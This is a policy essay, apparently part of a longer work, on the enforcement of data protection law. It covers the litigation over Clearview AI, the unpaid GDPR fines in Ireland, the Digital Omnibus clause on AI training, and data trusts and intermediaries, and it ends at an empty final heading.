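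In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator's decisions, accepted the argument about foreign agencies and found that the regulator had no jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal, a higher court, reversed this on 6 October 2025. Its decision, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), holds that the exemption covers only activities over which EU member states have kept control. A private company does not qualify just because its clients carry out state functions.

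The judges also read "monitoring" broadly. Automatically collecting, sorting and storing data can be enough, even if no person watches anyone, if someone may later use the data to profile people. *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR*, a commentary by the law firm Ashfords, lists some of the "behaviourally rich" pictures the tribunal had in mind, such as those of someone drinking, smoking, holding money or attending a sports event. The law also applies to a company whose processing relates to monitoring by somebody else, including its clients.

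This definition seems right for Clearview, which collects and maps a face long before any police force asks about it. But it will need limits, because an ordinary web archive also stores pictures of people drinking, and somebody could later use it to build a profile of them.

The ICO, the British regulator, welcomed the ruling in its statement *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) as confirmation that it could act against companies anywhere in the world. But Clearview got permission to appeal again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. It had apparently not ruled by early December.

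Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the arguments as presented by Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator in the case. The charity says that Clearview claims no exemption for its own activities. The appeal therefore fails if the court decides that Clearview itself monitors people, and the argument about foreign police matters only if Clearview's clients alone do the monitoring. This is an opponent's summary of Clearview's case, but the logic looks sound.

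Clearview told the court that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). This is plausible because a photo rarely shows where its subject lives, so Clearview may be unable to remove UK residents without also removing many other people. If the regulator wins, the First-tier Tribunal must still decide whether Clearview broke the law. If it finds that Clearview did, the regulator will have a valid fine against a company in New York, as the French and Italian authorities already do.

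noyb has tried to get around this problem through criminal law. Article 84 of the GDPR lets member states add penalties of their own, and section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act provides for up to a year in prison for some deliberate misuse of personal data. On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers. Max Schrems remarked that prosecutors pursue even stolen bicycles across borders. A conviction would matter mainly if the managers travelled to Europe, but a threat to their freedom of movement may worry them more than a bill their company doesn't pay. noyb's annual report of August 2026 gives no outcome.

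### Fixed damages in Illinois

People in Illinois can sue companies themselves instead of waiting for a regulator. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires private companies to get written permission before they collect scans of people's faces. A court can award $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus lawyers' fees, and can order the company to stop. Unlike people claiming compensation under the GDPR, Illinois residents do not have to prove damage or put a price on a scan of their face.

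With fixed damages, Clearview would owe $1 billion if it had negligently scanned a million Illinois residents, more than four times the company's estimated value of $225 million in January 2024. Courts have since reduced the risk for companies. Each person can now recover damages only once instead of once per scan, even in cases already pending when Illinois changed the law in 2024, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

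The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, sued Clearview under the Illinois law and settled in May 2022. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois law. Clearview also had to let Illinois residents opt out. Companies such as Walmart and Bank of America had used the service, but since the settlement, and possibly earlier, its only customers have been American government agencies and their contractors.

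One private lawsuit changed Clearview's conduct more than all the European fines, partly because an American company cannot ignore an American court. People who want to opt out of the database still have to send Clearview a picture of themselves, because it can find their photos only by their face.

### A stake in the company

Other people across the United States sued Clearview in a class action, in which a few named claimants represent everyone affected. A retired judge who mediated the settlement talks said the company could not pay even a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars. The European fines might therefore also have bankrupted it if anyone had been able to collect them.

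Under the settlement, the claimants would receive the value of a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about $51.75 million on the January 2024 estimate, if the company went public, merged or was sold. A court-appointed settlement master could also sell the stake or, no later than 30 September 2027, demand cash equal to 17% of the revenue Clearview had earned since the court approved the deal.

Nobody could tell claimants how much they would get. The settlement gave each Illinois resident ten shares in the fund, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. With invented numbers of claimants, and before lawyers' fees, a fund of $51.75 million would pay:

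| Where claimants live | Number of claimants | Shares each | Payment each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 100,000 | 10 | $172.50 |
| California, New York or Virginia | 200,000 | 5 | $86.25 |
| Elsewhere in the US | 1,000,000 | 1 | $17.25 |

In this example, even the Illinois residents get less than a fifth of the $1,000 that the law sets for a negligent violation.

None of the eight original representatives accepted the deal, so the lead lawyers replaced them with four people who did. The settlement did not require Clearview to change anything. Public Citizen, the advocacy group whose lawyers represented two objectors, argued that the deal effectively made people endorse the activity they had sued over, and might pay them nothing. A bipartisan coalition of states backed the objectors. According to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025), the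 states wanted Clearview at least to let everyone in the country opt out.

The Seventh Circuit upheld the settlement despite these objections. An order against Clearview would almost certainly have required a trial, which could have used up the company's money, and the claims of people outside Illinois were weak. The objectors also said it was unfair that victims would earn more as Clearview's business grew. The judges called such criticisms thoughtful but left the future of facial recognition to legislatures.

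Claimants who mainly wanted money had reason to keep Clearview in business. Those who wanted to be removed from the database might have preferred its bankruptcy, although a buyer could then have acquired the photos.

On 13 July 2026 the court cancelled the approval for another reason. Every representative who had agreed to the settlement lived in one of the four favoured states, so nobody had negotiated only for the people with one share. The judges said that without separate representation they could not tell whether the ratio of ten to one was fair. The same danger exists in any organisation that bargains for people with unequal legal rights, including a data trust, because members with strong claims can gain at the expense of those with weak ones.

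The case is back in the lower court more than six years after the first lawsuits, and nobody has received money from the settlement. Ines could not have joined it anyway, because it covered only people in the United States.

### Fines imposed and fines paid

Most companies that receive large GDPR fines have offices and money in Europe, but those fines often go unpaid for years too. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads most cases against the big American platforms, says it had imposed €4.04 billion in fines by the end of 2025. According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), the total had reached about €4.5 billion by September 2026, of which companies had paid barely €20 million, or less than 0.5%.

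Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them, so a company can postpone payment for years by appealing. The authorities can fairly reply that a fine under appeal can still be collected. Google has plenty of assets in Ireland and will have to pay if its appeals fail. A right of appeal is also reasonable when a single office can fine a company €530 million, as the Irish authority did with TikTok in 2025.

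Litigation takes up a lot of data protection authorities' time. The EDPB was a party to 15 cases in the EU courts in 2025. Meta, its subsidiary WhatsApp or TikTok brought ten of them, and the Irish authority brought another three to challenge EDPB decisions. noyb reports that the EU's General Court dismissed the Irish authority's claims in January 2025 and that the authority must now investigate part of a 2018 complaint against Meta.

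The authorities also reply that orders change conduct even while a fine is under appeal. In September 2026 the Irish authority fined Google €403 million over location data and gave it six months to correct its processing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ireland’s data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data*). The authority had earlier delayed Meta's AI training by 11 months without fining the company. Companies that want to keep doing business in Europe have a reason to cooperate that Clearview lacks. But they can ask a court to suspend an order as well as a fine.

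noyb's figure that only 1.3% of cases end in a fine needs similar care. The share was 6.84% in Slovakia but only 0.26% in Ireland. Many cases do not deserve a fine. Half of the data breaches reported to the Irish authority in 2025, for example, came from correspondence that went to the wrong person. The authority also helped companies and complainants from several countries reach 163 friendly settlements that year.

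Fines still seem to matter to companies that have not received one. In a 2024 noyb survey, 67% of data protection professionals said that a fine against their own company would lead its managers to comply better, and 62% said that fines against other organisations had some influence. These are opinions, not measurements, but the respondents know how their managers react.

Delay is a more serious problem than the share of fines. The Irish authority received 16,160 new cases in 2025 and concluded 11,734. noyb has 460 cases pending and a staff of about twenty. It says its work has led to €2 billion in fines, many of them uncollected because of appeals. In October 2026 it announced that Norway's authority had fined the advertising company Xandr €8.5 million over a complaint noyb filed in 2020. Lack of money partly explains the delays. Austria's authority announced in September 2025 that budget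 cuts were forcing it to restrict its work, and noyb has complained to the European Commission that the cuts breach the duty to fund the authority properly.

The EU has adopted a procedural regulation that is meant to speed up cross-border cases and applies from April 2027. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, or 12 months in simple cases. In the most complex cases, the 15 months can be extended by up to 12 more. The regulation also sets common rules on which complaints authorities must accept and when each side can be heard.

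noyb thinks that the deadlines are too long and the procedures so complicated that they may slow cases down. The Commission's original proposal would have largely excluded complainants from their own cases, and Parliament and the Council restored some basic rights for them. Even 27 months would be a clear improvement on the six years of the Xandr case, provided that authorities have the staff to meet the deadline. But the clock stops at the draft decision, so the regulation will not shorten the appeals that keep Irish fines unpaid. Nor will it help against Clearview, which the Italian authority fined within nine months of the 2021 complaints.

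## The Digital Omnibus proposal to change the GDPR for AI

Faster procedures help data subjects only as long as they still have rights to enforce. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR itself as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several laws. Its most disputed provision would state in the GDPR that companies may develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests.

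The package came as two bills. One, in force since July 2026, amended the AI Act, mainly by postponing deadlines. The other, which Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) calls the Data Omnibus, contains the GDPR changes, along with new rules on cookies, cybersecurity reports and data intermediaries, and is not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its position on 21 October 2026, but negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has a position too. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February 2027.

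### How the AI clause disappeared and came back

The Commission's AI provision, Article 88c, drew criticism at first. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in EU institutions, published a joint opinion on the package. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, they agreed with the Commission's premise but thought the article unnecessary, and wanted clearer conditions if lawmakers kept it.

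The member states then rejected it in their draft of 15 April, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Their draft of 21 May still left out the article, but Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*, found new language suggesting that AI developers could rely on legitimate interests after all.

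Cyprus, which chaired the Council's meetings until the end of June, argued against a special rule for AI in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note to the governments' negotiators. It said that the safeguards in Article 88c mostly repeated duties already in the GDPR, and that a special rule would break with a law that treats all technologies alike. It also saw the rule as "potentially prejudging how the legitimate-interest balancing test should be conducted". Cyprus preferred a sentence in the preamble that gave AI as an example of a legitimate interest.

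Ireland took over the Council presidency on 1 July, and by September its leaked draft again contained a full article, now numbered 88bis. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October but adopted a revised text two weeks later. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it.

These governments had different complaints. Germany wanted stronger protection for trade secrets and a prior assessment of the law's effects. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Estonia, Bulgaria and Latvia had objected that the AI clause violated the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. noyb's *AI* (2026), published two days after the vote, attributes the decision to the support of Germany and other large states. That account of the vote is misleading, although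 Germany had pushed for even looser rules.

### What would change

*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the main points of the Council's text (ST-14756-2026-INIT). For automated decisions, the last column of the table relies on the Council's documents from February to June.

| | Current GDPR | Commission proposal | Council text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training and operation | No rule specific to AI; controllers can rely on legitimate interests if they pass the three-part test | Article 88c confirms that legitimate interests can cover both, and requires data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object | Article 88bis also confirms this and keeps the balancing test, but refers only to general safeguards and the existing right to object |
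| Definition of personal data | Any information relating to an identified or identifiable person | Data are not personal for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person | Definition unchanged, but under a new Article 25a pseudonymised data are not personal for a recipient who cannot identify the person |
| Access requests | The controller can refuse if it shows that a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive | It could also refuse people who use the right for purposes other than data protection, and would need less proof that a request is excessive | Easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests |
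| Automated decisions | Prohibited if the effects are significant, with three exceptions | Allowed in the same three cases, including under a contract even if a human could have decided | Governments dropped the change in February, and Cyprus did not list it among the GDPR changes in June |
| Sensitive data in AI | Prohibited unless a general exception in Article 9 applies | New exception for sensitive data left in a dataset or model despite efforts to avoid them | Exception only for data that are there incidentally; the developer must delete what it finds or, if it cannot, keep it out of the model's answers |

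The definition of personal data probably matters most in the long run, because every right in the GDPR depends on it. Pseudonymisation means replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes. Suppose the forum where Ines, the nurse in Ghent, writes about her back operation replaces her name with a number, keeps the key linking the two, and sells the posts to a developer. Under Article 25a, the posts would not be personal data for the developer if it could not find out who she was. If the developer passed them to someone who could, it would be processing personal data.

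This largely follows a 2025 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, so it may change less than critics fear. Cyprus rejected the Commission's version because the status of data would depend on the "specific capabilities and organisational arrangements of a particular entity". The same criticism partly applies to Article 25a. Ines can't see what a developer can do, and if the developer decides that it can't identify her, it has no reason to answer her requests. A post that mentions night shifts at a named hospital may also identify her without giving her name. The Council wants the EDPB to explain how pseudonymisation has to work in practice, and much will depend on how strict the EDPB is.

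The Commission's proposed change to access requests would have given Uber a much stronger case in Amsterdam, where it failed to show that the drivers were abusing the right of access. A study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the proposal weakens workers' data rights, as Muna Turki reported in November in netzpolitik.org's series *Digitaler Omnibus*.

The governments have been more cautious. In June Cyprus opposed letting controllers reject a request merely because they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that it was excessive, because this would not match the Court of Justice's latest case law. Cornelißen notes that the Council's October announcement leaves unclear how much easier it would become to refuse requests. Cyprus also listed new criteria to help authorities decide which *complaints* are excessive, which could matter a good deal to noyb because it relies heavily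 on complaints.

In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed the governments' decision to leave the rules on automated decisions unchanged. If Parliament agrees, borrowers and customers will keep the protection they won against SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet.

The Council's text is stricter on sensitive data than the Cologne court, which let Meta use posts about other people's health until those people requested their removal. The text requires developers to delete any sensitive data they find, even if nobody complains. But a developer that searches less thoroughly will find less to delete.

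The Council would also relax the rules on reporting data breaches. Today a controller must report a breach to the authority unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In future it would report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, within 96 hours instead of 72. This would spare authorities many reports about letters sent to the wrong address, but they would also hear less about small failures that could be signs of larger ones.

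### Does Article 88bis presume that AI training is lawful?

noyb thinks so. On its reading, processing personal data in the context of AI would "automatically be lawful", because the law would assume that the company's interest overrides everyone else's. Schrems calls this a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The governments describe the change as a clarification of the legal basis, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

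The wording supports the governments' position. The Commission's Article 88c applies to processing that is "necessary for the interests of the controller", so the developer still has to prove necessity. Such processing "may" rest on legitimate interests, unless the data subject's interests prevail. Article 88bis refers to the same legitimate-interests provision of Article 6, which includes the balancing test. Ines could still argue that her privacy outweighed a developer's wish to use her post, and an authority could still agree.

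So "automatically" misstates the law, but the clause could still influence the balancing. The Cologne court readily accepted that building an AI assistant was a legitimate purpose. The harder question is how much that purpose weighs against people's privacy, and judges may give more weight to an activity that lawmakers have singled out. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), by the teachers' union federation ETUCE, warned in September of a "legislative presumption" that AI development has significant value to society. The Cologne judges had already relied on the AI Act's preamble to soften the ban on processing sensitive data, and an article in the GDPR itself would be a much stronger argument.

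The history of direct marketing suggests a smaller effect. The GDPR's preamble has always named direct marketing as a possible legitimate interest. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice acknowledged this but still held that Meta could not rely on legitimate interest to personalise advertising without consent, partly because users could not reasonably expect it. But a preamble has less force than an article, which is presumably why Cyprus offered wording in the preamble to avoid an article.

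The most likely result is a moderate shift in favour of developers, and even that may be worth a lot of money to them. If a company has spent €50 million on a model and sees a 20% chance that an authority will order its deletion, its expected loss is €10 million. A clause that halves the chance cuts that loss by €5 million, but Ines gets nothing in return.

She would get less from the Council's version than from the Commission's. The Commission would have let her object without giving a reason, whereas the Council refers only to the existing right in Article 21, which requires a reason and lets the developer refuse on compelling grounds. Because every developer would have had to offer the Commission's opt-out, it would also no longer have counted in their favour in the balancing test, where the EDPB gives credit only for safeguards that go beyond the law.

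noyb objects that the Council's reference to Article 21 adds nothing, since the right would apply anyway. Cornelißen reads the clause as extending the right to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. If courts agreed, Ines could also object when a chatbot company relied on its contract with her, which she cannot do now. It would be a real gain, but one that depends on a generous reading.

noyb's strongest criticism concerns the word "operation". Training is a fairly definite activity, but *operating* an AI system could include a hospital screening applicants or a bank reading its customers' messages. Schrems expects companies to invoke the clause for any project with "some 'AI' component". *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, also criticises the Commission for leaving "operation" undefined and using the vague phrase "where appropriate".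 It adds that the proposal lets member states reintroduce a consent requirement, which could give developers different rules in different countries. The vague wording and possible national differences both work against the measure's aim of providing legal certainty.

### Would lighter rules help smaller firms?

Aura Salla, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the proposal, believes that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. The economic argument for looser rules is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If the legal work for an AI product costs €100,000, that is a tenth of a start-up's €1 million budget but a negligible share of Meta's. Strict rules would then protect the largest controllers from competition and make the power asymmetry worse.

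There is good evidence that something like this happened in 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supplied them with advertising, analytics and other technology. In the week after the GDPR began to apply, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share.

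A market can become more concentrated even if every company in it loses customers. Suppose that, out of 100 websites, 80 use Google and each of four smaller suppliers serves 20. Google has half of the 160 connections between websites and suppliers. After a new privacy law, Google keeps 76 websites and each rival keeps 12. Google loses 5% of its customers, but its share rises to 61% because each rival loses 40%. The standard index of concentration, which adds up the squares of the companies' shares, rises from 0.31 to 0.41.

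Peukert, Bechtold, Batikas and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*. They tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR applied until six months after. Websites reduced their connections to outside technology suppliers, even where the law did not bind them. All suppliers lost business, but Google lost relatively less and increased its share of advertising and analytics.

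Later studies looked at other economic effects of the GDPR. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. They found that European firms reduced their stored data by 26% and their data processing by 15% compared with similar American firms, as if data had become about 20% more expensive. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They attributed the disappearance of about a third of the apps to the GDPR and found that the number of new apps fell by half.

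The GDPR was meant to cause some of these losses. A company that stores 26% less data may have deleted records it never needed, which the regulation calls data minimisation. Johnson and colleagues found that the overall rise in concentration had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted among advertising suppliers, whom regulators watched most closely. Comparing the app store before and after May 2018 also cannot fully separate the effects of the GDPR from those of other changes in the market.

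The findings support the claim that a demanding privacy law costs small firms more, at least at first. They give much weaker support to Article 88bis, because none of these studies concerns AI training and the clause would not remove the fixed costs that hurt small firms. A start-up would still have to document its reasons, inform people and answer their requests. The clause would also apply to companies of every size, so Meta would benefit too.

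noyb goes further and argues that the biggest companies would benefit *most*, because most European firms have neither comparable amounts of data nor the capital to compete. It offers reasoning for this, not measurements, and how convincing it is depends on the data. Meta has two decades of posts and messages, while a start-up in Ghent may have 10,000 customers. Permission to use one's own data is worth far more to Meta. But anyone can scrape the public web, and there a clear rule might help the start-up more, because it can't afford years of litigation to find out what the law means.

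Supramundane Agency's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026) makes a similar point about uncertainty, which large companies can absorb as a cost of doing business. This is a good argument for clear rules, but not necessarily for lighter ones. A precise ban would also be clear, as would a precise list of safeguards like the one the Council removed from the Commission's article.

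To relieve small firms more directly, Germany proposed exempting certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR altogether. Ströbele Romero reports that observers considered this unrealistic and even some of Germany's allies did not support it. The Council instead asked the Commission to report on whether the GDPR's burdens on smaller firms are proportionate.

Salla has also suggested including European data in trade talks with the United States, so that American companies would at least have to pay for it. Governments would then negotiate over people's data, with far more bargaining power than any trust could have. However, Ines might never receive any of the money, and nobody would have asked her whether she wanted to sell her data.

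### Influence on the law

Even if the GDPR were perfectly enforced, lawmakers could still weaken its protections. The Court of Justice may yet decide whether Meta could train on users' posts without consent, but if Article 88bis becomes law first, the court may have to judge later training by different rules. The proposal's paragraph on access requests could also take away part of what the drivers spent years winning in their cases against Uber.

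Controllers have organised to influence these changes. On 24 June 2026, two days before ambassadors were due to discuss the package, European technology associations sent the governments a joint letter, FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026). It called for simpler rules so that companies could spend less time on compliance and more on building products. Over 30 associations signed a joint appeal, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by AAVIT, a Czech industry association that was among them. Germany and seven other countries then asked for more time, and the Council took the item off its agenda. AAVIT welcomed the postponement but called it a limited success.

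This does not prove that the associations caused the delay. Germany had circulated its own proposals two weeks before the letter, and it may have shared the industry's views without taking instructions from it. noyb's *KI* (2026) reports that Germany also wanted to restrict people's rights to information and rectification against AI companies, which goes well beyond what the Council adopted.

On the data subjects' side, noyb, EDRi and the teachers' unions campaigned against the AI clause. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) scored members of Parliament on more than 1,000 amendments. According to Rijo, noyb rated 248 amendments from the centre-right European People's Party as weakening privacy. These ratings reflect noyb's own view of what privacy requires, but they let voters see who proposed which amendments.

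The Council's change of course on the definition of personal data is probably data subjects' greatest success so far. CERRE notes that governments rejected the Commission's version after the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion. Both are public bodies created by regulation, with a legal duty to defend data protection and the staff to read a bill of this length. They could therefore represent people who would never have written to a minister themselves.

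They would have had little reason to. Suppose a clause costs 400 million people €1 each and brings five companies €50 million each. The public loses €400 million, more than the €250 million the companies gain, but each company has good reason to spend €1 million on lobbying, while nobody would give up an afternoon to save €1. Unlike companies, people can vote, but hardly anyone chooses a party for its position on Article 88bis.

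The EU's handling of the bill made this imbalance worse. The Commission proposed it without an impact assessment, and Cyprus reported in June that a significant number of governments had complained about this. A company can calculate what it would gain from a new clause, but without an official assessment, nobody has to add up the small losses spread across a continent. Several of the Council's drafts also became public only through leaks, which specialist organisations can follow but Ines cannot.

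In June the civil liberties network Liberties described the Council as the surprising defender of the GDPR's core protections. It warned that Ireland, with its record of lax enforcement, might push through aggressive changes once it chaired the Council. The AI article returned under Ireland, but the chair can only propose a text, and just three of the 27 governments voted against it.

Parliament is now working through more than 1,500 amendments, and the two members in charge of the proposal disagree about its purpose. Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda", while her Social Democratic colleague Marina Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection and cannot imagine that weakening it would make Europe more competitive.

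Political decisions could also weaken a data trust, because it could bargain only with the rights the law gives its members. If Parliament accepted the Commission's proposed limit on access requests, controllers could refuse a trust's requests on the ground that it wanted the data for negotiations.

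## Data trusts and other intermediaries in practice

No data trust is known to have won anything from an unwilling controller, even with the rights in the current GDPR. To test their idea, Delacroix and Lawrence helped set up the Data Trusts Initiative, which pays for research and pilot projects. A donation from the Patrick J McGovern Foundation, an American charity, funds the initiative, according to *Data Trusts Initiative*, a page by ML@CL, Lawrence's research group at Cambridge. The EU and California have passed laws on other kinds of data intermediary. The EU created a supervised class of neutral intermediaries. California lets people appoint agents and runs a website that passes their deletion requests to hundreds of companies.

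### Three British pilots

The initiative offered its first research grants in December 2020 and asked for pilot proposals in July 2021, according to news items from Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology. Gardner (2022) announced two pilots on the department's website in March, arguing that only trials could settle most open questions about what a data trust is and how it works.

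One pilot, in the small Devon fishing town of Brixham, aimed to give residents more influence over how their data are shared and used. Neighbours can meet and argue in person, which makes a trust easier to organise. But a large company could probably do without the data of one small town, so Brixham's trustees would have had little to bargain with.

The second pilot was attached to Born in Scotland, a study that will follow many Scottish pregnancies and the babies born from them during the 2020s. Jessica Bell of the University of Warwick led the pilot, with the study's team in Edinburgh and the Association for Young People's Health as partners. According to the University of Warwick's *About the Project*, health studies usually belong to a university or hospital, a separate charity or company, or a body created by statute. A trust seems a natural fit for this study because babies cannot consent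 and trustees have looked after children's interests for centuries.

The third pilot, the General Practice Data Trust, concerned family doctors' records. In 2021 the English health service announced a plan to collect these records centrally, and more than a million people opted out of data sharing in about a month. The government postponed the plan. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2023) expresses the hope that more people will take part if they understand exactly how their data will be used and researchers ask permission differently.

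In both health pilots, the organisations that wanted the data were researchers or a public health service, which had good reason to cooperate. The pilots could therefore test whether people share data more willingly through a trust, but not whether trustees can compel a reluctant company to act. There is no public record of trustees in any of the three making access, erasure or portability requests for members. A controller could have questioned their authority to do so, because Article 80 of the GDPR does not cover such requests.

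None of the three pilots seems to have become a working legal trust with a published membership. University of Warwick's *Born In Scotland Data Trust* describes an effort to "explore" the model and investigate how to put it into practice, and the project's *Research Outputs* include a July 2023 explainer on the opportunities and challenges for health research. There is little public record of any of the three pilots after 2023. This is weak evidence against data trusts, because a few small, grant-funded projects could not supply the missing legal right to delegate. But it suggests that trusts will not spread without either that right or a steady income.

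The Open Data Institute ran separate pilots a few years earlier, as part of a British government programme on AI. It found great demand for data trusts among organisations, and thought the trusts could help where the parties to a data-sharing project had conflicting interests. One of the pilots dealt with wildlife data. The pilots involved organisations that already held data, so they did not test whether individuals could pool their rights.

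### The "urban data trust" in Toronto

The best-known project to use the name was even further from the original idea. In 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public development agency, chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan Quayside, a new lakeside district. Sidewalk wanted to fit the streets and buildings with sensors, for instance to count pedestrians and adjust traffic lights. Many people in Toronto asked who would control the data.

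Sidewalk responded in its 2019 master plan by proposing an "urban data trust" to oversee data collected in streets, parks and buildings. Any organisation that wanted to install a sensor, including Sidewalk, would have had to apply to the trust with a risk assessment. Sidewalk acknowledged in the plan that this was not a trust in the legal sense. A small board with members from government, business, universities and the community would have run it, and fees from the organisations collecting data would have funded it.

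People walking through Quayside would not have put any rights into the trust, could not have left it for a stricter one, and would have had no claim against its board as beneficiaries. Sidewalk, which hoped to collect the data, had also designed the body that would decide whether it could. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as Sidewalk's adviser in 2018 because the company would not guarantee that others would remove identifying details from data as soon as they collected it.

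Still, the plan had one advantage over a trust that people join voluntarily. A street camera records everyone who passes, so it makes little sense for each passer-by to have a different trustee with different terms. A single body that reviews the camera before anyone installs it protects both residents and visitors, and the camera's operator cannot turn to a rival trust with looser terms. Such a body is in effect a planning authority for data, and like other planning authorities it needs a legal mandate and members whom the public can remove.

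Sidewalk dropped the urban data trust in October 2019 during negotiations with Waterfront Toronto, before the trust's board had reviewed any sensors. That left data oversight to existing law and public bodies. In May 2020 Sidewalk abandoned the whole project, citing economic uncertainty.

### Neutral go-betweens in the EU

The EU Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, regulates *data intermediation services*. These services set up commercial relationships for sharing data between an open-ended number of data subjects or data holders and those who want to use it. The definition expressly includes services that help data subjects exercise their rights. Privacy-Web's *DGA in de praktijk*, a Dutch overview, distinguishes three types: services between companies, such as dataset marketplaces; services between individuals and data users; and data cooperatives.

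The closest thing in EU law to a data trust is the data cooperative, which the Data Governance Act defines. Its members are individuals, sole traders or small businesses, and its main tasks include helping them exercise their rights and negotiating the terms of processing before they consent. The Commission's 2020 proposal stated that people could not delegate their GDPR rights to a cooperative. The preamble to the final Act says only that these rights are personal and that people cannot waive them. A cooperative can advise its members and propose terms on their behalf, but the Act does not oblige a controller to negotiate with it or to accept its requests in place of its members' own.

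The Act's main protection is a duty of neutrality. An intermediary may not use the data it handles for its own purposes, and it must run the service through a separate legal entity. Its prices may not depend on whether a customer buys its other services. It must notify the authorities before it starts, and it may use an official label once they have approved it. These rules address the conflict of interest that worries critics of information fiduciaries, since a company that may not exploit the data has less reason to act against the people who supplied it.

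Neutrality is different from loyalty, though. An estate agent who has to be neutral between buyer and seller can't push for a higher price. The Act partly recognises this by requiring intermediaries that help individuals exercise their rights to act in those individuals' best interests, and its preamble mentions a fiduciary duty. It doesn't make clear how an intermediary should reconcile this duty with fairness to the companies on the other side, and few intermediaries have had to do so in practice.

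The Commission had expected 100 to 150 intermediaries. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) that accompanied the Digital Omnibus reports that only 27 had registered by November 2025. That figure includes business marketplaces, so the number representing people like Ines must be smaller. The French authority reported that companies were avoiding the Act by claiming to serve only a "closed group", so the figure may also miss some services.

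*Data altruism organisations* have done worse. These non-profits collect data that people donate for public-interest purposes, such as medical research, and can register voluntarily for a trust label. MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake* (2025) reports that only one had registered by May 2025 and that the Commission dropped its plan to write a rulebook for them. Respondents to a Commission consultation named administrative or legal complexity as the biggest obstacle to altruistic sharing, followed by low trust and lack of money.

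### Why so few registered

Governments were slow to appoint the authorities that supervise intermediaries. In May 2024 the Commission began proceedings against 18 of the 27 member states for failing to name one, and six still had not done so in November 2025. In the Netherlands, the consumer and markets authority took on the role only in November 2024, more than a year after the Act began to apply, and later approved the first Dutch intermediary (ACM's *Data Governance Act*).

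The staff paper also blames the rules. Half of those who answered a survey by the European Data Innovation Board, an expert group, found the requirement for a separate legal entity especially burdensome. One medium-sized company put the extra cost at more than €1 million. In an evaluation for the Commission, intermediaries complained that the Act restricts them from enriching data or analysing it across sectors, which are the services customers would pay for. These companies would profit from looser rules, but their complaints are consistent and point to a real problem, because an intermediary that may only pass data along has very little to sell.

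The Commission estimates the fixed costs of an intermediary at about €250,000 a year. If a data cooperative charged each member €10 a year, it would need 25,000 members just to cover them. Few people would pay even that for a body that controllers are free to ignore. This lack of bargaining power may explain the absence of intermediaries for individuals better than administrative costs do, but the staff paper hardly discusses it. Two companies that want to exchange datasets can both gain from a marketplace, but a data broker is already getting the data it wants and has little reason to bargain with individuals.

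### What the Digital Omnibus would change

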